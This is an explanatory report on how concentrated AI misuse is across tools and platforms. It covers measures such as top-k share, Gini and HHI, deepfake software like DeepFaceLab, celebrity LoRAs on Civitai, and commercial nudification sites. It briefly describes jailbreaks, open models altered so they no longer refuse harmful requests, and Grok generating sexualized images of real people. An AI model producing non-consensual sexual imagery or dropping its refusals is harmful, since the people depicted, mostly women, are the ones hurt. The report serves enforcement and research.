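# How concentrated AI misuse is in a small number of tools and interfaces

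## What does it mean for misuse to be concentrated?

AI misuse means using an AI system to harm someone or break the law, regardless of the system's intended purpose. Examples include sexual images of real people made without their consent, chatbot-assisted fraud, and ready-made attack software. People do this through an interface, which is the program, website or bot they use to operate a model. Misuse is concentrated when a small number of tools or interfaces account for most of it, and dispersed when it is spread thinly across many.

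Concentration matters to anyone deciding where to act, because a hosting company, app store, payment firm or police unit can deal with only so many cases. If three websites account for four-fifths of some kind of abuse, removing them stops most of it, at least for a while. Pursuing each program achieves little when the abuse is spread across a thousand small ones, and a regulator may do better to look for something they have in common. Concentration alone does not make a tool a good target, though, because its users may move to another one (displacement). A chokepoint is a stage that most activity must pass through and that few parties control. A popular file that anyone can copy and repost is not a chokepoint, because no small group controls it.

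### The supply chain behind a tool

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats AI development as a network of organizations. An organization is upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's work, and the recipient is downstream. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar network of models and datasets. Describing misuse calls for a simpler version with a few stages.

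A company or research group first trains a base model. If the developer lets anyone download, run and alter the trained parameters, the model is open-weight. Other people may then train it further on new data to produce a fine-tune. They may also make a LoRA, which takes less computation. A LoRA is a small add-on file that adapts a larger model, for instance to reproduce one person's face. Some people make uncensored models by altering open-weight models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A third party may then package the altered model, usually by compressing it, so that it runs easily on an ordinary computer. Users access the packaged copy through an interface.

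Distribution platforms serve every stage of this chain. They include app stores, code repositories, messaging services and Hugging Face, the most important website for open-weight models. Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public models in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Some chains are shorter. When a company runs its own chatbot, it controls the model, the interface and most of the distribution, and someone who wants to misuse the chatbot may need only a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Other chains have many branches. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees through 1.86 million Hugging Face models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from the base model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen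 as compressed copies, and the other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes.

Misuse can be concentrated at one stage and scattered at another, so a claim about concentration needs to name the stage. A thousand websites could offer the same abusive service while passing their customers' requests to one model, or one website could draw on a thousand hobbyists' models. Concentration also varies by stage in ordinary AI use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations in February 2026 descended from one family of base models, Alibaba's Qwen. At the packaging stage, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that the makers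 of uncensored models were scattered while the repackagers were concentrated.

### Three measures and an invented example

In a hypothetical example, people used ten tools 1,000 times in total. The most-used tool had 500 uses, the next had 200, then 100, 50 and 50, and the last five had 20 each. If $x_i$ is the number of uses of tool $i$ and $s_i$ is its share of all uses, the most-used tool's share is 0.5.

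The top-k share is the part of all activity that goes through the $k$ largest tools. With the tools ranked from largest to smallest,

$$C_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

The top-1 share here is 50% and the top-3 share is 80%. The top-$k$ share is the easiest measure to explain and the closest to an enforcement decision, since it gives the share of activity that acting against the top $k$ tools would interrupt. Its weakness is that the analyst picks $k$, and can make almost any market look concentrated by picking a convenient value.

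The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all the tools together. It is 0 when every tool has the same use and approaches 1 when one tool out of very many has everything. With the $n$ tools ranked this time from smallest to largest,

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

In the example, the weighted sum $\sum i\,x_i$ is 8,550, so the Gini is 17,100/10,000 − 11/10 = 0.61. The Gini is also half the average gap in uses between two tools picked at random (the same tool can be picked twice), divided by the mean uses per tool. Here the average gap is 122 uses and the mean is 100, which again gives 0.61.

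The effective number of tools starts from the sum of squared shares and takes its reciprocal:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}$$

The squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 5 × 0.0004 = 0.307. That is also the chance that two uses drawn at random went through the same tool. The reciprocal is about 3.3, so these ten tools are as concentrated as 3.3 tools of equal size would be.

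Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) expresses shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. U.S. agencies generally consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms. The invented example scores 3,070. However, the 1,800 threshold is meant for judging company mergers, and there is no particular reason it should mark a turning point for misuse.

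The measures can disagree. Two equally used tools have a Gini of 0, and so do two thousand, although the first case is far easier to police. Longpre and colleagues point out that the HHI gives most weight to the leaders, whereas the Gini reflects the whole distribution. For choosing which tools to target, the top-k share and the effective number are usually more informative, and the Gini is best read alongside the number of tools.

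Cen and colleagues applied these measures to the legitimate AI industry. The effective number of companies was 18.4 out of 740 for ties involving computing hardware and 38.2 out of 559 for ties involving data, so hardware was roughly twice as concentrated as data. They counted publicly documented relationships between companies, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration.

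### What to count

Measured concentration depends on what counts as a use. In the invented example, suppose ten people each used the largest tool fifty times, and 500 other people each used one of the other nine tools once. The largest tool would then have half of the uses but only 2% of the 510 users, and the second-largest tool would have 39% of the users.

Real counts also diverge, though less dramatically. Wu and colleagues compared two popularity counts that Hugging Face publishes for each model, monthly downloads and users' likes. Across 66,909 models, the rank correlation between them was 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order. Lambert and Brand found Qwen far ahead in downloads, but DeepSeek had the largest share of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

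Each possible unit has its own defects:

- A list of tools gives a program with three users the same weight as one with three million.
- Downloads record that someone fetched a file. Automated test systems fetch the same small models again and again, and a firm may download a model once and then serve thousands of people with it.
- Visits include people who look at a site and leave.
- Users are closer to what most people have in mind, but one person may hold several accounts or use several tools.
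- Victims are often what matters most, and they are hard to count. Many never find out, and one victim may appear in images from several tools.
- Severity requires somebody to decide how many crude insults equal one case of extortion. If the worst cases came from the five smallest tools in the example, a list of targets based on uses would put those tools last.

Measured concentration also depends on the period covered. Longpre and colleagues ranked Google first among model developers over all time, with 6.5% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the leader was lmstudio-community, a repackaging group, with 16.4%. The results also depend on whether downloads of a repackaged copy are credited to the repackager or to the developer of the base model. Longpre and colleagues treat both as valid and use one or the other depending on the analysis. In work on misuse, this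 choice can decide which stage looks concentrated.

The right unit for measuring concentration depends on the purpose. A payment firm would want shares of revenue, for example, and a victims' charity would want shares of victims. Readers can reasonably expect writers who claim that misuse is concentrated to state the unit, and not to present a share of downloads as a share of harm.

### Ordinary use is lopsided too

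A finding that a few tools account for most of some kind of misuse may be true but unremarkable, since a few tools account for most of nearly everything people do with AI.

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models (0.035%) drew 80% of all downloads, and 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tunes.

Longpre and colleagues found that downloads were less concentrated, with 2,875 of 851,000 models (about 0.34%) making up 49.6% of the total. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and their data spanned five years in which the leading models changed. The cleaning and the longer period probably each explain some of the gap between the two results. In both datasets, well under 1% of the models accounted for about half of the downloads or more.

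Websites follow the same pattern. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in 2026 on a study by the search-optimization agency OneLittleWeb of 9,531 AI tools, which together drew an estimated 144.5 billion visits in the year to April 2026. The top 100 received 89.69% of those visits. ChatGPT received 44.76%, and that share alone puts the effective number of tools below five. These are third-party estimates, and the study included established products such as Salesforce and Zoom that have added AI features. The agency's monthly ranking, *10,876+ AI Tools tracked and ranked by web traffic in April 2026*, also lists some companies twice, once for the main site and once for a product page. Corrections for this would change the percentages a little but seem unlikely to overturn the pattern.

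Misuse is therefore unusually concentrated only if it is more concentrated than the use of AI tools in general, which is already high. If 100 of 10,000 abusive sites took 90% of the visits, that would be about as concentrated as AI tools in general, and it would need no explanation specific to criminals or abusers. This comparison matters less for enforcement. It would still help police to know that they could reach 90% of visits through 100 sites, even if visits to translation tools were just as concentrated.

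Percentages are also hard to compare between lists of very different sizes. Figures such as 0.035% are so small largely because they count hundreds of thousands of models that almost nobody downloads, so a small, hand-picked list of abusive tools will nearly always look less concentrated. It is safer to compare the ten largest in each list.

### What the counts miss

There is no register of abusive tools, so researchers usually find them by searching for words that suggest abuse. Popular tools rank higher in the search results. Wu and colleagues note that Hugging Face users can sort models by downloads or likes, and that models near the top are easier to discover. A researcher who sorts the same way sees the same models first. Searches may never turn up an obscure tool with an innocent name.

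The starting point of a search has a similar effect. Cen and colleagues began with 36 large model providers and ran English-language Google searches for words such as "partnership" and "investment". They say their coverage is densest around those providers. Even a mild popularity filter can remove most of the field. Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models left before they dropped those with fewer than two likes, and 66,909 afterwards. That filter is sensible for a study of what makes models popular, but it would remove most of the less popular models that a measure of concentration needs to count.

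Leaving out small tools raises some measures of concentration and lowers others. Here is the invented example in its original form, as a researcher would see it after finding only the five largest tools, and with ninety more tools that had one use each.

| | All ten tools | Only the five largest | Ten tools plus ninety tiny ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 50% | 56% | 46% |
| Top-3 share | 80% | 89% | 73% |
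| Gini coefficient | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.307 | 0.377 | 0.258 |
| Effective number of tools | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

An incomplete search overstates the share of misuse that involves the most misused tools and, here, understates the Gini coefficient. The top shares change by about a tenth and the effective number of tools by less than a fifth, even though the count of tools halves in one case and grows tenfold in the other. The Gini is less stable, and a careful search for small tools can raise it sharply even if people's behavior hasn't changed.

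Private use is a harder problem because searching cannot reveal it. Someone who runs a model on a home computer generates no visits and perhaps a single download. 10a Labs could not capture private repositories or self-hosted models. Lambert and Brand accept the same gap in their figures, but argue that the usage data available from other sources show the same broad trends as downloads. That argument is reasonable for ordinary use but weaker for misuse, because people who break the law have a reason to stay off public platforms, and their hidden activity may look quite different from what is visible.

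Even when some misuse is hidden, we can put bounds on a group of tools' true share. Suppose three named tools have 80% of the visible activity, and 30% of all activity is hidden. Their true share is 56% (0.8 × 0.7) if none of the hidden activity goes through them and 86% if all of it does. Narrowing that range takes evidence from outside the original count, such as payment records or the contents of a seized server.

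## Do most deepfakes come from a few programs and model-sharing sites?

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording in which AI imitates a real person. Around 2020, most amateur deepfake videos probably came from a few related programs. People have since moved to general image and video models, which they adapt to imitate one person at a time. Researchers now find that these adaptations rely mostly on a few base models and that one website hosted most of them, though thousands of people made them.

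### The claim that DeepFaceLab made 95% of deepfakes

DeepFaceLab is a free program, first released in 2018, that replaces a person's face in a video with someone else's. Its developers wrote on the project's page that it had made more than 95% of deepfake videos. A copy of the page from about March 2020, preserved on DagsHub's *DeepFaceLab* page, gives no source or method for this figure. In the project's own technical paper, *DeepFaceLab*, Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) called the program "the current dominant deepfake framework for face-swapping." They mentioned more than 100 million views of videos made with it but did not estimate its share of all deepfake videos.

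It is hard to see how the developers could have measured DeepFaceLab's share of deepfakes. The program ran on users' own computers, people could get it through torrents and file-hosting sites, and no one had to say which program they had used to make a video. The owner archived the project in November 2024, and GitHub's *DeepFaceLab* page no longer includes the claim. The figure still appears in another user's copy on GitHub, last changed in September 2021, and on SourceForge's *DeepFaceLab* page.

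Two research groups have checked which tools people used, and both found DeepFaceLab well ahead of other programs. Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, collected 1,062 face-swap videos from YouTube in early 2020. They could identify the program for only 241 of them, and 94.2% of those came from DeepFaceLab. That is close to the developers' figure, but it depends on uploaders naming their software. The group also used "DeepFaceLab" as one of its search terms, which probably raised the program's share.

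Pu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect DeepFaceLab faces in the other 821 videos. In testing, it caught 70% of DeepFaceLab faces, and 90% of the faces it flagged were made with DeepFaceLab. It flagged 243 of the 821 videos. Adding the 227 videos whose uploaders had credited DeepFaceLab gives 470, or 44% of the YouTube sample. The real share was probably higher, since the classifier missed some faces, but 44% is far below 95%.

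Pu and colleagues also collected 807 videos from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, by searching for "zao". They attributed all of them to the phone app Zao, a result that the search term nearly guaranteed.

Cho, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, repeated the exercise three years later with 2,000 videos from YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and Bilibili. They identified the tool for 465 videos by reading the posts, asking the uploaders or looking for watermarks. They found 16 tools, and DeepFaceLab accounted for 74.8% of the 465 videos. Because the tools behind the other 1,535 are unknown, DeepFaceLab's share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 17% to 94%.

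A larger problem with using either study to support the claim is that both research groups left out sexual videos, which made up nearly all deepfakes at the time.

### Eight repositories with one ancestor

The evidence on sexual deepfakes from that period comes mainly from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 seven months earlier, and 96% of them were pornographic. Most of the pornographic videos (13,254) were on sites dedicated to deepfake pornography, while mainstream pornography sites hosted 802. The four largest dedicated sites had drawn more than 134 million views.

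The audit also found that the code behind most amateur deepfakes sat in eight GitHub repositories (project folders), according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. All eight were versions of code by the anonymous Reddit user u/deepfakes, who started the craze in late 2017. The two most popular had more than 25,000 stars between them. Stars are public bookmarks, so they are decent evidence of interest in a project but weak evidence of how many videos people made with it. Ajder told the magazine that his team had largely skipped the dark web and had searched little beyond English-language sites.

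The origins of deepfake programs are better documented than their market shares. FaceSwap, from 2017, grew out of u/deepfakes' code, and DeepFaceLab began as a fork of FaceSwap, a copy that other developers modify independently. FakeApp, an early closed-source program, was rumored to use the same design. All 241 YouTube videos that Pu and colleagues could attribute came from one of these three programs.

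If the rumor is right, everything the researchers could identify on YouTube descended from one person's code. The code was extremely concentrated, but this gave nobody much control. After Reddit closed the original forum in February 2018, programmers kept improving copies of the code.

### From hours of training to a single photo

The early programs were hard to use, which limited who made deepfakes. FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab use an encoder, a neural network that compresses a picture of a face into a short numerical description, and a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the face from that description. The user trains one encoder on footage of both people and a separate decoder for each person. Because both people share the encoder, it learns to encode expression and pose, while each decoder learns what one person looks like. Running a frame of person B through the encoder and then person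 A's decoder produces A's face with B's expression.

Users must train the model again for each new pair of people. In a comparison with rival programs, Petrov and colleagues limited training of a small, low-resolution model to an average of three hours on one consumer graphics card. The last version of the project's GitHub page warned that there was no "make everything ok" button and that users should expect to spend time building their skills.

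Petrov and colleagues built DeepFaceLab from published research models that find a face in a frame, locate its features and mask out hair or glasses, and they made most of these parts interchangeable. Tools with different names could therefore share many of the same components.

Single-photo tools let people make deepfakes without training a model themselves. Zao, an app from the Chinese company Momo, went viral in China in September 2019 for placing users' faces into film and television scenes from one uploaded photograph. Momo ran the app and kept its method secret. Hobbyists later released open programs that also worked from one picture. One developer, in a description copied on GitHub, told users that they needed "no dataset, no training." He had added a check to stop his program from working on inappropriate media, but anyone could remove it because the code was freely editable.

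Single-photo programs also changed the supply chain. A DeepFaceLab user trained a new model for each pair of faces. With a single-photo program, somebody trains a model once on many faces and everyone else reuses the file, so a good pretrained model can end up inside many differently branded apps. None of the studies discussed here measured how many apps share a given model, so they can't rule out that the supply of models is very concentrated.

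Easy tools also seem to spread the activity among more people. Pu and colleagues found 80 YouTube channels posting face swaps, and the busiest fifth had posted 75% of the videos. On Bilibili, where the videos came from Zao, they found 477 channels, and the busiest fifth had posted only 49%. More than 90% of the Bilibili channels had uploaded one or two videos. Part of the gap comes from the search method, since on YouTube the group looked for channels that mainly posted deepfakes.

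### Image models and thousands of add-ons

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) follows the shift from small face-swap projects such as DeepFaceLab to large generative models, including text-to-image models, in the 2020s. Some of these models also share training data. General-purpose image datasets such as LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned pictures from the web, contain pornography and intimate images posted without consent, and models trained on them can produce similar pictures.

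Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model in 2022, giving hobbyists a base for LoRAs trained on pictures of one person. A LoRA works only with its base model, but it is easy to share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models, where uploaders tag their models by subject. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% were LoRAs. The tag was not limited to well-known people. More than 1,000 of the models carried Instagram tags, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

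The models came from 2,804 accounts, and one account had uploaded 975 of them, or 2.8% of the total. Almost half of the accounts had uploaded only one model each, together contributing about 4% of the total, and the other 1,400 or so had uploaded the remaining 96%. Based on the published counts, banning the ten busiest accounts would probably have left most of the collection in place.

Downloads of celebrity deepfake models appear to be less concentrated than downloads of open models in general. The 100 most popular of these deepfake models, 0.29% of them, had about 1.4 million downloads, just under 10% of the total. On Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues found that about 0.34% of models received roughly half of all downloads. The two sites count downloads differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real difference in concentration. That makes sense if each file depicts one person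 and different users want different people.

To see who the targets were, Hawkins and colleagues took a second sample of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. Flux is a newer open-weight image model from Black Forest Labs. The researchers excluded rarely used models and read each name and description to decide whether the model reproduced an identifiable person. A little over 2,000 did, and 96% of those depicted women.

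About nine in ten of the deepfake models in the sample were on Civitai. This suggests that Civitai was the main public host, although the cutoffs for rarely used models differed between the two sites and the researchers didn't look at a third. The larger count of 34,439 covers only Civitai, so it doesn't show how many models were elsewhere. Neither the sample nor the larger count includes private collections. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so these figures describe the market before that change.

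The study counts any model built to reproduce a real person as a deepfake, whether or not anyone used it for sexual images. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged "nude". Civitai did not allow sexual depictions of real people on its pages, so uploaders had a reason not to mention that use. The 14.9 million downloads therefore show how easily people could get the means to make deepfakes, but not how many abusive images followed.

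Users changed base models faster than they changed sites, and they can take up a new model within months of its release. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December it had 1,271 deepfake variants in the hand-checked sample, compared with 810 for Stable Diffusion. In that month, 44.3% of the new Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample depicted identifiable people. The researchers chose these two model families in advance, so their data cannot show what share of all deepfake models the two accounted for.

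*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) later found a similar pattern in sexual deepfakes shared on the anonymous forum 4chan. Stable Diffusion models had made 42.7% of the images, and Wan, a family of open-weight video models from Alibaba, had made 66.5% of the videos. Although thousands of files adapt these models, the two base families account for a large share of the deepfakes posted there.

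People now have more interfaces to choose from. Deeptrace found eight main repositories in 2019, and *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs that people without technical skills could use.

### Who asks for deepfakes

Civitai also ran a marketplace called Bounties, where a user could describe a picture or model and offer a reward to whoever made it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for LoRAs, which suggests that many requesters wanted a reusable tool more than a single picture. Rewards averaged between five and six dollars, though some people seem to have paid extra outside the marketplace.

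Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to sort the requests, and one person then checked every suspected deepfake. They confirmed 323 requests for images of real people, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but that is probably an undercount, because the model was given only the title and description of explicit requests.

They then measured how unevenly requests were spread among requesters. The busiest 20% made roughly half of the requests, and the Gini coefficient was 0.45 for deepfakes, 0.41 for work-safe requests and 0.37 for explicit ones. The table compares their results with those for YouTube and Bilibili channels.

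| Who was counted | Share from the busiest fifth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels posting face swaps | 75% | Pu and colleagues |
| Bilibili channels posting face swaps | 49% | Pu and colleagues |
| Civitai users requesting deepfakes | 56% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Civitai users requesting work-safe content | 53% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Civitai users requesting explicit content | 49% | Ghosh and colleagues |

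Deepfake requests were slightly more concentrated than any other kind on Civitai. There were only 323 of them, so a few busy users could account for the difference between a Gini of 0.45 and one of 0.41. None of these Ginis is especially high, and the invented example with ten tools in the previous section had a Gini of 0.61. Banning the busiest fifth of deepfake requesters would have left 44% of the deepfake requests.

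### What an anonymous forum can show

After Civitai's ban, forums became a more important place to look. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analyzed 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan thread devoted to synthetic intimate imagery and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. People on 4chan swapped models, LoRAs and advice, while the activity the researchers could measure on Reddit was mostly advertising for paid nudification services.

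For 4chan, the researchers labeled a few hundred comments by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it with keyword rules to label the rest. They worked only from the text, without viewing the images. The classifier recognized roles such as teacher or requester well, but actions such as sharing or asking less well. Most of its errors were missed labels, so the counts tend to be too low.

Ten named users, the ones whose posts drew the most replies and reactions, wrote 65.7% of all comments by named users. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because 4chan users are anonymous unless they choose a name, and only 391 people in the data had done so. Those 391 wrote 12,069 comments, about 4% of the total. The ten wrote 7,929, or 2.8% of everything posted.

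Either percentage could mislead. People who post constantly gain the most from a recognizable name, so the named group probably contains an unusual number of heavy users, and 65.7% would then overstate how concentrated the forum is. The 2.8% figure could be too low, because named users can also post anonymously, and the data can't distinguish one prolific anonymous poster from a hundred occasional ones. The method of bounds from the previous section gives almost no help, because with 96% of the comments unattributed, the ten users' true share could be nearly anything above 2.8%.

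Cui and colleagues concluded that a small cohort of active producers keeps the 4chan community going, the most prolific of whom had made 780 items. Medeiros and colleagues saw a similar pattern among named users. But anonymous accounts wrote 94.5% of the comments they attributed to producers, so nobody can say how many people made most of the material.

Of 26,523 requests on the forum, only 983 (3.7%) received a reply with an image or a resource, and the rate for requests to make a particular image was 0.4%. Some people may have received help elsewhere, and the classifier will have missed some replies. Material wasn't scarce, since users shared content in more than 111,000 comments over the same period, but producers seem to have posted what they liked and ignored most requests.

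Medeiros and colleagues suggest that this pushes people to learn to make the images themselves or to pay a service. They could track this only among named users, 172 of whom had posted images. Of those, 71 had started out in another role, and before posting their first image, 40 of the 71 had interacted with someone who taught or shared resources.

This is limited evidence that a few teachers create most new producers, though the researchers propose action against teachers. They reported no comparison with named users who never became producers, and people who spend a lot of time on a forum will encounter its teachers whether or not the teaching has any effect. Teaching comments made up just 1.3% of the total, but 90% of them were anonymous, so they could have come from a dozen people or a thousand.

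The guides are a better sign of concentration, because counting them does not depend on knowing who wrote what. Users posted links to the same guides each time they opened a new thread, so a newcomer would have seen much the same short list as everyone else. The researchers found that these guides linked to 156 LoRAs depicting 141 famous women and included instructions for making more.

Counts based on celebrities also miss many deepfake targets. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the people depicted in their 4chan material were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Public sites are poor places to look for models of private individuals, since few people want to download a model of someone they have never heard of. A user can instead train a LoRA at home or use a tool that needs only one photo, and neither appears in the download counts of a model-sharing site.

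### Models that run on the offender's own computer

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, sees a similar preference for local tools among offenders. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models that run on a person's own computer as "the tool of choice for offenders" and identifies LoRAs as a main reason the material is spreading so fast. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use commercial cloud models, because members worry that companies keep records that could identify them.

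This is the judgment of analysts who read these forums, not a count of images by model, and the forums attract people who are unusually careful about surveillance. Users of the 4chan thread were less cautious. Medeiros and colleagues found that xAI's cloud-based Grok accounted for about 13% of the model mentions there, and Stable Diffusion for about 12%. Whether people use a company's service or a local model therefore probably depends a good deal on how much their community fears being caught.

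The analysts also warn that they see only part of the problem, since people can keep models on offline devices and share them through encrypted networks. Download counts and forum posts may therefore be least reliable for showing which tools people use in the most serious kind of abuse.

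## How much nudification passes through a few commercial services?

Nudification services are websites, apps and bots that turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexual image, so users don't have to run a model themselves. Of the sites researchers have found, the largest gets a little over a fifth of the visitors, and some operators run more than one site. But for about two weeks around New Year 2026, the largest public source of sexualized images was Grok, a general-purpose chatbot on the social network X.

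### How the business works

A customer uploads a photo and typically gets one to five free images. After that, the service sells credits, at roughly $0.10 to $0.50 an image, or a subscription, usually $10 to $20 a month. These prices come from *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that works on extremism and online abuse. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the investigations company Graphika, found services selling their credits as "gems" and "desires."

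The services typically run on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, which hobbyists also adapt on Civitai. ISD's researchers did not generate any images, for legal and ethical reasons, and did not report which model each site used. Many sites could be front ends for the same two or three models.

Services also pay other people to find customers. An affiliate posts a link with a tracking code and earns a commission when someone who follows the link pays. One site offers affiliates up to 40% of the revenue and claims to have paid them more than $2.6 million, which Patane could not verify. If that figure is accurate, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales for the site. ISD found dedicated affiliate pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites it surveyed. Some TikTok users said they would get free credits for each promotional video they posted.

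### The largest site's share

ISD compiled its list in March 2026 by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and following links from the results and from social media posts. Its researchers then checked by hand that each site offered a way to make sexualized images. Together, the 181 sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The most popular site had more than 9 million, about 22% of the total.

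These are modeled estimates from the web analytics company SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. SimilarWeb counts a unique visitor once per site, however often they return, so a person who uses up the free images on three sites adds three to the total. Free trials give people a reason to do this. The total therefore represents fewer than 40.1 million separate people, and the largest site reached more than 22% of them. If there were 30 million people, for example, it would have reached 30%.

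ISD did not publish figures for every site, but the largest site's share implies that the effective number of sites is between about 5 and about 18. It can't be much lower than 5 because no other site is larger than the top one, and it would reach about 18 only if the other 159 sites with data had equal audiences. For AI tools in general the number is below 5, so nudification sites are probably less concentrated.

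The ten largest sites drew 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. Their share of all visits can't be calculated from these figures because ISD gave no total for all 181 sites. The number of visitors is also unknown, since one person can make many visits.

The list also includes face-swap sites, photo editors and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors had no interest in undressing anyone. But the website figures leave out phone apps and Telegram bots, of which ISD found at least 36 dedicated to nudification.

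### Earlier counts

Other counts cover smaller groups of sites. ISD cites a 2023 Graphika investigation of 34 providers. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) added up visits to the sites named in a lawsuit against their operators. An earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), looked at 31 sites. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tracks ten leading sites.

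| Source | Period | Sites | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, cited by ISD | One month in 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| San Francisco City Attorney | January–June 2024 | Those in the lawsuit | Over 200 million visits (33 million a month) |
| Puglielli and Craanen | May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
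| ISD, ten largest sites | December 2025–February 2026 | 10 | 161 million visits (54 million a month) |
| ISD, all sites | December 2025–March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |

Between Graphika's count and ISD's, the total audience grew by about two-thirds while the number of sites grew fivefold, so the average site's audience fell from roughly 700,000 to 220,000. Part of that drop may come from a real increase in small sites. It could also be that ISD searched harder and defined its subject more broadly, and the two lists aren't enough to tell which.

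The gap between Indicator's ten sites and ISD's ten is harder to explain by growth, because the counts are only a few months apart and Indicator's sites had gained just 4% in the previous six months. ISD's list probably includes much bigger general-purpose sites. A researcher could therefore put monthly traffic to "the top ten nudification services" at 10 million or 54 million, depending on which sites qualified.

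The largest site's share has been steadier. The top site on Puglielli and Craanen's list had almost 4 million of 20.7 million visits, or about 19%, while the top site on ISD's much longer list had 22% of unique visitors.

### Fewer operators than sites

Many of the sites belong to the same people. Owners had hidden their registration details on 80% of the 181 sites, so ISD looked for other signs of common ownership and studied 28 of the busier sites by hand. It found at least 12 groups of sites with the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab), five groups sharing an internet address, and five matches between contact emails. In three cases, the terms of service confirmed that one entity ran more than one site. One site's pricing page sent customers to another site.

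A shared contact email or company name is much better evidence of a common operator than a shared internet address or favicon. Large hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same address, and developers who build sites from the same template may never change its default favicon. ISD did not estimate how many operators run the 181 sites. If all 12 favicon groups were among the 28 sites and each belonged to a different operator, those 28 sites would have at most 16 operators, but some of the groups may include sites outside the 28.

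Operators have reasons to keep several sites, including having spares if one goes offline. One operator ran a main site and a second with a similar name, plus three X accounts aimed at audiences of different genders or sexual orientations. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to sites with the same layout.

Common ownership means that the 22% share is a minimum for the largest operator, which may well have other sites on the list.

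### Who does the advertising

Promotion on X looks far more concentrated than traffic. ISD found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudification sites in the X posts it collected between December 2025 and March 2026. Two sites accounted for 2,632 and 2,062 of these links, or 82% of the total. ISD's search terms included the names of known tools, which would favor services the researchers already knew.

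Patane traced a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or fake, that had promoted one service since April 2025. By the end of February 2026, they had posted more than 74,000 times, or fewer than two posts per account, using 16 near-identical templates. Counting accounts would suggest a large, scattered campaign, even though they all advertised the same service.

The posts attracted almost no likes or replies and probably brought in few customers. Social media supplied only 3.6% of visits to ISD's ten largest sites. X accounted for 1.3 million of the 161 million visits, less than 1%, and YouTube sent more, at 1.82 million. More than half of the visits were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark or otherwise arrived without a traceable link, and a quarter came from search engines. Some of those people may have first seen the name on X, which the traffic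 data wouldn't show. Even so, the number of posts is a poor guide to where customers come from. Puglielli and Craanen found that X accounted for 70% of online mentions of nudification tools over five years, but they attributed several spikes in those mentions to suspected automated advertising.

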